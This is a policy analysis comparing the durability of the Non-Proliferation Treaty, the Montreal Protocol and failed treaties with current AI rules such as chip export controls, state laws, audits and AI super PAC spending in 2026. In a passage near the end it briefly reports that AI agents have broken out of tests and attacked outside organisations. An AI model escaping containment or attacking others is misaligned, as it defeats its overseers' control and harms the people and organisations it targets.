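Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported international rules mainly because it expected to profit from them. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with thin margins. Companies expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the engineering skill and the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to make them. If a company lost 60% of its sales volume but charged five times the price, its revenue would double (0.4 × 5 = 2). Its costs would rise too, but with less competition it could hope for better margins.

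Customers would pay those prices only if they could no longer buy CFCs. A ban in the United States alone would have left European producers free to supply the rest of the world, as they had after the spray-can ban. DuPont therefore made its support for the protocol conditional on assurances that it would not give European companies an advantage. The European companies suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough, and at first accepted only limits that left room for some growth. But they could also hope to sell substitutes. Refrigerator makers had less reason to object because the coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

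DuPont's original CFC patents dated from the early 1930s and had expired decades before it gave up CFCs. Some observers have suggested that the expiry prompted the decision, but DuPont officials denied this to Maxwell and Briscoe, and the dates support them. Control over the technology for replacing CFCs mattered more. In 1990 developing countries pressed for access to it, but governments refused to make companies license it, which protected the producers' investment in new processes and plants.

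### Did profit or science move the company?

DuPont's leaders gave a different explanation. Richard Heckert, the chairman in 1988, said the company had acted as soon as it had hard evidence. Another executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that nobody needed to, because DuPont had already turned towards substitutes in 1986.

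That explanation is convincing for 1988, but profit alone cannot explain what DuPont did in 1986. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, and DuPont knew about possible substitutes then, but it abandoned them when regulation seemed unlikely. The evidence and the threat of new rules changed in the mid-1980s. The environmental group NRDC had sued the EPA for failing to act, and NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* describes a settlement that required a decision on American CFC production by 1986. NRDC has an interest in stressing its own part, but Maxwell and Briscoe also report that Steed expected strict national rules unless the industry acted.

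Science and expected regulation therefore best explain when DuPont moved, but the profit motive that shaped what it wanted afterwards matters more for durability. Once DuPont had committed to substitutes, a return to cheap CFCs would have cost it money.

Companies that profit from a rule tend to defend the version that sells their product, as DuPont did. It opposed early limits on HCFCs, which it planned to sell as substitutes, and lost that fight in Congress. It also lost much of the electronics industry's business when those companies switched to water-based cleaners. Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerants in 2015, met the head of the EPA in 2017 to promote its newest coolants and, according to The Intercept (2018), to hold off more environmentally friendly ones.

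Even so, the pattern has repeated with HFCs, the gases covered by the Kigali Amendment. According to Courthouse News, an American trade group for makers of heating and cooling equipment joined 35 other industry and environmental organisations in asking the EPA to phase down the gases.

### Who defends the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The NPT has no corporate supporter comparable to DuPont, which backed the Montreal Protocol, but several groups would lose if the treaty collapsed. The five recognised nuclear powers would face more nuclear-armed rivals. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs inspectors whose work depends largely on the treaty, although they have no vote at its conferences. Countries that export nuclear equipment gain from rules that bind them all, much as chemical companies did, because otherwise an exporter that insists on inspections may lose a sale to one that does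 not.

Countries that gave up nuclear weapons or weapons programmes want their neighbours to keep the same promise. South Africa, which dismantled its bombs, helped broker the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear material. Each would have a strong reason to object if the other left the treaty.

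Differences in support may explain why some of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promises have lasted better than others. The treaty's five recognized nuclear powers and most other members want to stop new countries from getting the bomb. Disarmament has many supporters too, but mostly among countries without nuclear weapons, which have little power to make the five disarm.

### Who gains and who loses from AI rules?

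| Measure | Who bears the cost | Who gains | Strength of the defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Developers above the threshold | The public, and rivals just below the threshold | Weak, since nobody earns money from the number |
| Chip export controls | Nvidia, AMD and makers of chip equipment | American AI developers, and Chinese chipmakers | Strong in Congress, weak in industry |
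| Company safety frameworks | The company, if its rivals do less | The public | Some staff and campaign groups |
| Safety institutes | Taxpayers, and developers that get bad results | Security agencies, other governments and developers that want expert testing | Weak, since the institutes are small |
| State laws and the EU's AI Act | Large developers | The public, auditors, compliance lawyers and regulators | Moderate, and probably growing |

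In most rows of the table, each member of the public gains a little and a few companies lose a lot. An ordinary voter has almost no reason to follow a dispute over a compute threshold, while a developer can employ people to work on it full time.

Anthropic looks most like DuPont. It has already paid for safeguards that some rivals lack, so rules that bind everyone would reduce its disadvantage. But the CFC ban created a market for the substitutes DuPont wanted to sell, while a law requiring safety tests does not by itself lead customers to buy more of Anthropic's models. Anthropic has also defended rules selectively, since the federal bill it drafted in 2026 would have overridden some state laws.

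### Nvidia and AMD against the defence bill

The chip controls have the clearest losers. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) summarises a Politico report from September 2026 that Nvidia and AMD had stepped up their lobbying of the White House and the Commerce Department. The companies wanted officials to get Congress to remove or soften the chip provisions in the 2027 defence bill. They made the familiar argument that restrictions speed up Chinese chipmaking, and also warned that American companies would lose a large market.

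Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a campaign of nearly $10.5 million to preserve chip sales to China, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. The campaign cost about 0.4% of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from selling less advanced chips to China in a single quarter, so lobbying on this scale is worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of success.

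Chinese chipmakers are among the main winners from the controls. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50%. The Chinese government's preference for domestic suppliers accounts for part of this shift. Huawei cannot defend American export controls in Washington. But if the United States lifted them, Chinese chipmakers would have good reason to ask Beijing to keep Nvidia out, so American chip companies might regain less than they hope.

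In Washington, the defenders are politicians and campaign groups with little direct financial stake. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump on the controls during Xi's visit in September, while Republicans such as Jim Banks and Brian Mast sponsored the main bill. The defence bill is also useful to them because a Brookings Institution researcher quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) expects Trump to sign almost anything in it to get the military spending.

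Nvidia's position weakened sharply in November, when Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, became a scandal. The relationship came up at the Senate hearing on 3 December, according to Hendrix's transcript. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Banks used the hearing to accuse Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat his earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, and said Jensen Huang now claimed to support it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

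Nvidia has also begun to adapt. Faisal reports that it will require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. If officials accept this software as meeting a tracking requirement, Nvidia may come to prefer a law that holds AMD to the same requirement, which would resemble DuPont's change of sides on a smaller scale.

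### Could auditors become defenders?

Compulsory audits can give auditors a reason to defend the rule. Illinois's law will require every large frontier developer to pay for an outside audit each year from 2028. Audit firms that hire specialists for this work would lose money if legislators repealed the requirement, and they could explain to a committee what the audits had found. Developers with good results might also want rivals to face the same checks.

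Auditors would be a small group at first, since the law covers only a handful of developers. They would also benefit from audits whether or not the audits made AI safer, so they might defend expensive audits that no longer found anything useful.

Government evaluators are in a weaker position. The American testing centre is small and works for officials who can tell it what to publish. Outside testers such as METR can speak more freely, but they depend on developers for access to models. New York's oversight office has a better chance of lasting because it has its own funding and is backed by state law.

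### What campaign money bought in November 2026

Both sides of the argument over AI rules spent heavily on the midterm elections through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts their total at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. The money came from two networks:

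| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry's network wanted to block state AI rules and punish the politicians behind them. The industry defeated Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

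One race accounted for about two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the AI super PAC networks spent on primaries, according to Intercept figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links their change of tactics to a backlash against AI in both parties.

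Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans backed by either Leading the Future or the network on Anthropic's side lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

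A group's overall success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because the group can support candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026) shows this in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that such groups get much of their power from politicians' fear of them, and that this fear has diminished.

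*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger over data centres, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These results do not prove that voters will defend AI safety laws, because someone who votes against a data centre over electricity bills may have no opinion about audits or incident reports. State legislators can rewrite most of the American frontier laws, and super PACs on both sides have spent money on state elections (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

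### Could anyone have predicted the defenders?

Once a rule has survived, it is easy to find someone who benefited and call them its defender. Policy feedback theory is of little use to people writing AI laws if it can only explain the past. In *Designing policy for the long term*, Sewerin, Béland and Cashore (2020) describe newer research that tries to use the theory in advance.

Some predictions have been correct. Johnson expected older people to defend Medicare before they had received any benefits. Maxwell and Briscoe wrote in 1997 that climate policy would be much harder than the ozone treaty, because the costs would fall on concentrated industries and the benefits would be spread widely. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that governments agreed to later that year.

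An observer in 1987 could also have seen much of what made the ozone treaty durable. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, the largest publicly supported limits, and the cost of switching would be spread across millions of refrigerators and air conditioners. But nobody could have predicted all of it, and even DuPont did not foresee that electronics companies would switch from CFCs to water.

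In 2023, one could have asked who would lose money or work if an AI measure disappeared. For Biden's executive order, the answer was almost nobody, since companies earned nothing by reporting their training runs to the government. That correctly suggested that no industry would fight for the order. The same question is a worse guide to chip controls. It explains why Nvidia kept winning concessions, but not why the controls survived with so little support from business. Politicians of both parties saw China's access to chips as a threat, and this belief partly took the place of the profits that helped sustain the Montreal Protocol. Scandal also helped the controls survive, which no theory would have predicted.

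Compulsory audits seem the most likely of the current AI rules to create defenders with a financial stake, followed by chip tracking and the duties that pay for permanent regulators in New York and Brussels. A particular compute threshold is among the least likely, because auditors and regulators could do the same work under a different trigger. Timing may matter as much as design, because Congress could override the Illinois law before auditors earn any fees from it.

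## Is it fair to compare AI measures with two regimes that survived?

The NPT and the Montreal Protocol are famous partly because they have lasted, so judging AI measures against them could make treaties in general look too durable, a mistake known as survivorship bias. The two treaties are also decades older than any AI measure, they bind governments while most AI measures bind companies, and they cover technologies very different from AI. All four objections have some merit. Adding failed treaties and comparing measures at the same age largely answers the first two, but the difference in technology is harder to correct for.

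### Treaties that ended or emptied out

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* notes that it was of "unlimited duration" but had an exit clause like the NPT's. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States under that clause, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

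The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 also had no end date. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and within three years of its entry into force the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them under unusually intrusive inspections. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, according to the Arms Control Association.

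New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, had a ten-year term and an option for five more years. President Biden agreed to the extension two weeks after his inauguration (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Russia later offered to keep to the limits informally for another year, but the United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The American, Russian and Chinese presidents discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen in November and promised a "dialogue" on reducing the risks, but negotiations on new limits have still not begun (Arms Control Association, 2026, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*).

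The Kyoto Protocol stayed legally in force after it had lost its substance. Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and Japan and Russia refused to take on targets after the first period ended in 2012 (Low (2013), *Losing Canada, Japan and Russia in the climate regime*). The remaining members agreed on an amendment with targets for 2013 to 2020, but it needed 144 ratifications. Nigeria supplied the last one in 2020, hours before the deadline, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered (UNFCCC, *The Kyoto Protocol*).

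The Paris Agreement has kept nearly all its members, but the United States left in November 2020, rejoined 107 days later and left again in January 2026, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The American withdrawal from the underlying climate convention will take effect in February 2027, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

These examples weaken the idea that binding treaties last. But the ABM Treaty was in force for almost 30 years, the INF Treaty for 31 and New START for 15, far longer than any of the AI measures has existed. Famous failures are also a biased sample, because people forget treaties that never entered into force, such as the arms treaties SALT II, signed in 1979, and START II, signed in 1993.

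### How often do international organisations die?

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni avoided hand-picked examples by tracing 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed, having lasted 23 years on average.

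Successors replaced 61 of the organisations counted as dead, and another 40 merged with or joined other bodies. The rest, about a fifth of the 561, ended outright, mostly because members dissolved them or let them fall into disuse.

The organisations that ended early are the most relevant comparison for AI measures. Of the 561 organisations, 47 (roughly 8%) ended within ten years of their founding. All 561 can be counted because the data cover about ten years for even the youngest. The United States ended its federal compute threshold after 15 months and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule after 22. Two early losses among about a dozen prominent AI measures is a poor start by comparison. The comparison is loose, though, because an organisation has staff who will try to save it and a reporting rule does not.

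The share of existing organisations that died varied widely by decade. It was 29% in the 1940s, about 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, finds that outside shocks are a leading cause. European organisations were about seven times as likely to die as global ones, and security organisations were more likely to die than technical or scientific ones. Organisations with more members were more likely to survive, but that may be because successful organisations attract members.

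By these standards, the Montreal Protocol, a technical treaty with universal membership, was likely to last, and the NPT was less likely to. An AI agreement among a few allies, aimed at a military rival, would fall into the riskier groups on both counts. The figures are only a guide, because they leave out two-country treaties such as New START and agreements with no organisation of their own.

They also count any organisation that still shows some activity as alive. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, looked at how active international economic organisations had been since 1950 and found that about 52% were functioning, 10% were essentially dead and 38% were "zombies" that carried on without achieving much.

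*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that international organisations are more likely to die when a larger share of their members leave, but that they tend to survive the departure of a region's dominant power, which often returns after reforms. The Paris Agreement has already followed this pattern once, when the United States left and later rejoined.

### What did the treaties look like after four years?

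The main AI measures date from 2022 or later, so it is fairer to compare them with the treaties at a similar age.

| Treaty | Adopted | Condition about four years later | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1968 | In force, but France, China and many capable countries were outside | Permanent since 1995 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | In force, with the limit on interceptors halved | Ended in 2002 |
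| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | Tightened from a 50% cut in CFCs to a ban | Tightened many more times |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | All the banned missiles destroyed | Ended in 2019 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1997 | Not yet in force, and rejected by the United States | Last targets ran out in 2020 |
| Paris Agreement | 2015 | In force, but the United States had given notice | United States returned, then left again |

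A forecaster in 1972 would have had good reason to doubt that the NPT would limit the spread of nuclear weapons. India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil had not signed it. Japan, West Germany and Italy had signed but not ratified, and all three had the industry to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency had only just agreed on a standard form for its inspections. In 1974 India carried out its first nuclear test. The forecaster might well have expected the treaty to last its 25-year term, but few people would have predicted that only nine countries would have nuclear weapons half a century later.

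The Montreal Protocol looked much healthier in 1991. Governments had already strengthened it, China was joining, and the largest producer of CFCs wanted a faster phase-out. It would have been reasonable to expect the protocol to last, but the INF Treaty looked at least as healthy that year and later collapsed.

A measure's early condition is therefore a weak guide to its next thirty years, and it is too soon to conclude that the AI measures will fail. The chip controls have survived four years of changes, and the state laws have barely started. But when the NPT was the same age, its central promises still bound the countries that had joined, even though important countries had not. By contrast, President Trump revoked Biden's order altogether, and Anthropic withdrew its main promise after 29 months.

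AI governance looks better when the comparison starts from the arrival of each technology. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) notes that the NPT came about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons. Within four years of Hiroshima, an American plan for international control had failed at the United Nations and the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb. CFCs had been on sale for more than fifty years before governments agreed to limit them worldwide. Europe and California had binding rules for advanced AI within three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

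### Closer comparisons at home

Most AI measures are national, so national rules on other contested technologies are a better comparison than treaties. Research on human embryos is a useful case because Britain and the United States chose different legal forms for regulating it.

In 1990, under a Conservative government, the British Parliament banned researchers from keeping human embryos for more than 14 days and created an independent authority to license clinics and laboratories. Parliament updated the law in 2008, under Labour, and kept the 14-day limit. The coalition government that followed proposed abolishing the authority and giving its work to other regulators, but dropped the plan in 2013 after consulting the public.

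In the United States, President George W. Bush, a Republican, restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells in 2001, and President Obama, a Democrat, lifted the restriction by executive order in 2009. The British statute and its regulator, by contrast, outlasted several changes of government. Legal form probably explains only part of the difference. Embryo research divided the American parties, whereas British party leaders generally let members of Parliament vote according to conscience.

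American drug regulation shows that a light law can lead to stricter ones. Congress banned mislabelled medicines in 1906, required evidence of safety before sale in 1938 and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Presidents of both parties have kept the system. Supporters of California's AI transparency law hope for a similar progression, but the stricter drug laws followed disasters. A toxic medicine killed more than 100 people shortly before the 1938 law, and thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects before the 1962 law. AI has produced alarming incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but no comparable disaster.

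These national rules also survived, so the comparison should include a failure. In 1972 Congress passed a law creating the Office of Technology Assessment, a small expert body that advised it on science. A new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995, and it closed, although Congress never repealed the law. The office is a closer precedent than the International Atomic Energy Agency for the American AI testing centre, which does not even have a statute.

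### How AI differs from bombs and refrigerants

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Very fast |
| Producers | Nine countries | A few dozen CFC factories | A few leading developers and many followers |
| Visibility | Nuclear material leaves measurable traces | Instruments detect the gases in the air | Large data centres are visible, copied models are not |
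| Commercial value | None for bombs, some for nuclear power | Large, but a small part of most products' cost | Very large, across most industries |
| Substitutes | Protection by an ally | Other coolants, solvents and methods | None with the same benefits and clearly less risk |
| Evidence of harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Antarctic measurements, soon after the treaty | Real incidents, but no agreement about catastrophe |

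The speed of technical change matters most for rules that contain a number. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and inspectors still treat 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one weapon. The central estimate for AI's algorithmic efficiency is a sixfold improvement each year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen at that rate, it would have dropped below 5 grams within four years (6,000 g ÷ 6⁴ ≈ 4.6 g), and no inspection system could have coped.

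Restraint is harder when it means giving up something commercially valuable. A government that gave up nuclear weapons could keep its power stations, and a company that gave up CFCs could still sell refrigerators. In AI, a model that writes a company's software may also be able to attack other companies' software, so limiting the dangerous ability can remove a useful one.

### Is the nuclear analogy a mistake?

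Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both suggested an international body for AI along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue against the idea in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), for three reasons:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, most of whose uses have nothing to do with weapons.
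2. Nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI has no input that suppliers can withhold so completely. Chips come closest, yet smugglers move them, rivals can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.
3. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

The nuclear regime has been described as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Export controls on AI can at best delay outsiders' access.

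Their second point is partly right. The Megaspeed case shows how easily a buyer can hide its identity, and Chinese companies have released strong models that anyone can download. But Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia, so suppliers can withhold more than the argument implies, at least for a few years.

The third point is that AI's value increases gradually. This makes it hard to say where a forbidden zone begins, which is the problem with capability thresholds. It may also make an agreement easier to keep, because a country that cheats a little gains only a little. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a breakthrough to superintelligence could give its creator a lasting lead, in which case AI would look more like nuclear weapons.

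Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, add that inspectors can find tiny traces of nuclear material but have nothing similar to look for in software. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, but that was in June 2023, before AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked outside organisations. The attacks do not prove that a catastrophe is likely, but they make it harder to call the concern purely hypothetical.

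Both pairs of critics prefer models such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Telecommunication Union. Governments founded the union in 1865 for the telegraph, and its members now revise the rules on radio frequencies at regular conferences. Its history shows that an international regime can survive rapid technical change. However, every country wants to avoid radio interference, so the union rarely has to ask anyone to give up something valuable, whereas an agreement to delay a powerful AI model would require that sacrifice.

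McNamara thinks the nuclear record is still useful if people look beyond the NPT. One Cold War idea is for a single power to take a voluntary step to reduce risk and keep pressing the others to respond. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. According to the Arms Control Association, the two countries cut their deployed short-range arsenals by an estimated 5,000 and 13,000 warheads respectively without a treaty, though nobody could fully verify the Russian cuts.

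*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) defends a narrower use of the analogy. It argues that international inspectors can give governments information they would not accept from a rival, even though punishment still depends on the great powers. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had extensive inspections, but the United States left it in 2018, two years after it took effect.

Wasil also questions how long an AI agreement needs to last. If it were meant to give scientists time to learn how to build advanced systems safely, 10, 30 or 50 years might be enough. By that standard, the INF Treaty, which lasted 31 years, could count as a success. But an agreement that only delays dangerous AI succeeds if researchers use the time well, and fails otherwise.

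### Which comparisons hold up?

Comparing lifespans directly is not fair. The NPT's 56 years are a poor guide to what to expect from a three-year-old measure, and an even poorer one for a company policy. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, is a fairer comparison for the safety frameworks.

Comparisons between particular procedures are much fairer, because they do not depend on how old the measures are. It is fair to compare the EU's power to change its compute threshold with the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, although the threshold may need changing far more often. The chip controls are more like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export lists than the NPT itself, since the controls and the lists both restrict physical goods that only a few suppliers can make.

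The comparison of early reversals also holds up, though the sample is small. Any explanation of why the two treaties lasted also has to account for other treaties, including the INF Treaty, which ended despite clear limits and intrusive inspections.

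## Which design features explain why the two treaties lasted?

Most of the features credited for the success of the NPT and the Montreal Protocol also appear in treaties that failed. Of ten commonly cited features, only serious consequences for leaving were present in both lasting treaties and missing from three failed ones, and with so few cases that could be a coincidence. Today's AI measures are mostly easy to revise but also easy to abandon. Governments could borrow several features from the treaties, including expert panels and trade restrictions, but they cannot create cheap substitutes or great-power support by writing them into an agreement.

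### Ten features and five treaties

Comparing treaties gives a rough test of each feature. A feature is not necessary if a treaty lasted without it, and not enough by itself if a failed treaty had it. The failed treaties here are the ABM and INF treaties, which the United States left, and the Kyoto Protocol, whose targets expired.

| Feature | NPT | Montreal Protocol | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty | Kyoto Protocol |
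|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision without ratification | For the 1995 extension only | Yes | Technical details only | Technical details only | No |
| Long or indefinite term | 25 years, then permanent | Indefinite | Indefinite | Indefinite | Indefinite, but targets expired |
| Costly exit | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Benefits reserved for members | Civilian nuclear trade | Trade in controlled chemicals | The other side's restraint | The other side's restraint | Carbon trading |
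| Payments to reluctant states | Technical help | Yes | No | No | Some |
| Verification | Inspections | Mostly self-reporting | Satellites | Intrusive inspections until 2001 | Expert reviews of national reports |
| Permanent expert body | Yes | Yes | Joint commission | Joint commission | Yes |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cheap substitutes | For allies of nuclear powers | Yes | Partly | Yes, other missiles | No |
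| Great-power backing | Yes | Yes | Until 2001 | Until the 2010s | Not from the United States |

Some entries are matters of judgement, but the main results do not depend on the closest calls.

| Feature | Did a lasting treaty manage without it? | Did a failed treaty have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without ratification | Mostly, the NPT | Only for details |
| Long or indefinite term | No | Yes, ABM and INF |
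| Costly exit | No | No |
| Benefits reserved for members | No | Yes, Kyoto |
| Payments to reluctant states | Partly, the NPT | Partly, Kyoto |
| Verification | Partly, Montreal | Yes, INF |
| Permanent expert body | No | Yes, Kyoto |
| Few producers | No | Yes, ABM and INF |
| Cheap substitutes | Yes, the NPT for many members | Yes, INF |
| Great-power backing | No | Yes at first, ABM and INF |

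### Inspections and permanence were not enough

The INF Treaty had intrusive inspections and still collapsed, but it is an imperfect test of whether inspections help treaties last, because the right to inspect ended in 2001, years before the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. A larger sample also suggests that strong verification is not enough to make a treaty last. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of ways to check compliance and the access that inspectors get. The four agreements with the highest scores, START I (58.69), New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.82), have all expired or collapsed. The Biological Weapons Convention (18.82), the Antarctic Treaty (17.35) and the Seabed Treaty (13.82), which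 bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, have much lower scores and are still in force.

This does not mean that inspections shorten a treaty's life. Miars and colleagues explain the high scores mainly by the United States and the Soviet Union having equal reason to check on each other, and treaties between rivals are also the most likely to end in a dispute. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted only in the sense that it is still legally in force, since the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while a party to it.

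An unlimited term also does not guarantee that a treaty will last. The ABM Treaty had no end date and an exit clause much like the NPT's. The United States used that clause to withdraw and lost little. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which had never entered into force. The two exit clauses are too similar to explain why only the NPT lasted. The number of members explains more. The ABM Treaty had two sides, so one withdrawal ended it, while the NPT continued without North Korea.

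### The NPT lasted without an amendment

Governments have never amended the NPT and have updated its inspections and export lists through other bodies. It has therefore lasted without adjustments like the Montreal Protocol's, which are often the first feature people suggest copying.

The NPT also needed less revision than the Montreal Protocol because the materials for a bomb have changed so little. Without its adjustments and amendments, the Montreal Protocol might still be in force today, but it would require only a 50% cut in a few CFCs. Easy revision therefore explains the protocol's effect on the ozone layer better than its legal survival. Kyoto shows the danger of lacking easy revision, since its second set of targets gained legal force on the day they expired.

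### What makes leaving expensive?

A country can expect to lose trade in controlled chemicals if it leaves the Montreal Protocol, and in nuclear equipment if it leaves the NPT. The NPT's text does not mention this penalty. Koremenos (2014) argues that negotiators may leave punishments out of a treaty on purpose, and contrasts the NPT with the coffee agreements of the 1960s and later, which specified punishments in detail.

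This explanation needs two qualifications. First, leaving is expensive partly because so many countries joined the treaties. If only ten countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, a country outside it could have traded with all the other non-members. Second, the cost depends on which country leaves. North Korea had little trade to lose. When the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, it reimposed sanctions on Iran and faced no comparable penalty.

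### How much can five treaties show?

Suppose that none of the ten features had anything to do with durability, and that each treaty had an even chance of having each one. The chance that a given feature would appear in both lasting treaties and in none of the three failures is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. The chance that at least one of the ten would do so is:

1 − (31/32)^10 ≈ 27%

The calculation is rough because the features are not independent, but it shows that one successful feature out of ten is weak evidence.

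Five treaties are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. A single counterexample refutes the claim that inspections guarantee survival, or that a treaty must be easy to amend to last. These features may still help in combination with others, but ten features can combine in 1,024 ways, too many for five treaties to test. The sample also leaves out every technology that governments never managed to limit. This is a large omission because arms control is "the exception rather than the rule", according to the think tank CNAS (2022).

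Larger samples have not settled which design features matter. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026) used a database of 128 arms control agreements to study why some governments sign but do not ratify. The number of verification mechanisms in a treaty, whether it had dispute procedures, and whether it had two parties or many made no statistically significant difference to ratification. They suspect that domestic politics matters more. However, a few agreements account for most of the missing ratifications, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. It also measures whether governments join, not how long they stay.

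### Governments design treaties around their problems

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) argues that governments choose treaty features to solve the particular problems they face. It studies five kinds of choice: who may join, which issues to include, how much to centralise, who controls decisions, and how flexible the rules are. If this is right, comparing treaties by their features alone can mislead. For example, governments demand the strongest inspections from the rivals they trust least, so a treaty with strong inspections may fail because of that distrust rather than because of the inspections.

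Three of their predictions are especially relevant to AI:

- Governments want more flexible agreements when they are uncertain about the future, because a fixed bargain may turn out badly for them.
- Flexibility becomes more expensive as membership grows, since more governments have to take part in each renegotiation.
- Uncertainty also makes governments want a veto, to protect themselves from decisions they did not foresee.

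A worldwide AI treaty would face all three pressures, because it would need frequent changes and have many members, each nervous about being outvoted. Koremenos and colleagues mention that creating a body with the power to adjust an agreement's terms can reduce the burden of renegotiation. The Montreal Protocol's members act as such a body when they vote on adjustments. They accepted this partly because an adjustment can only change limits on chemicals already on the list, so no member risked a completely new obligation.

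The theory also requires rules to be "incentive compatible", meaning the members who are supposed to impose a penalty must have a reason to do it, as they did with the ozone trade bans.

### Can a short agreement last longer?

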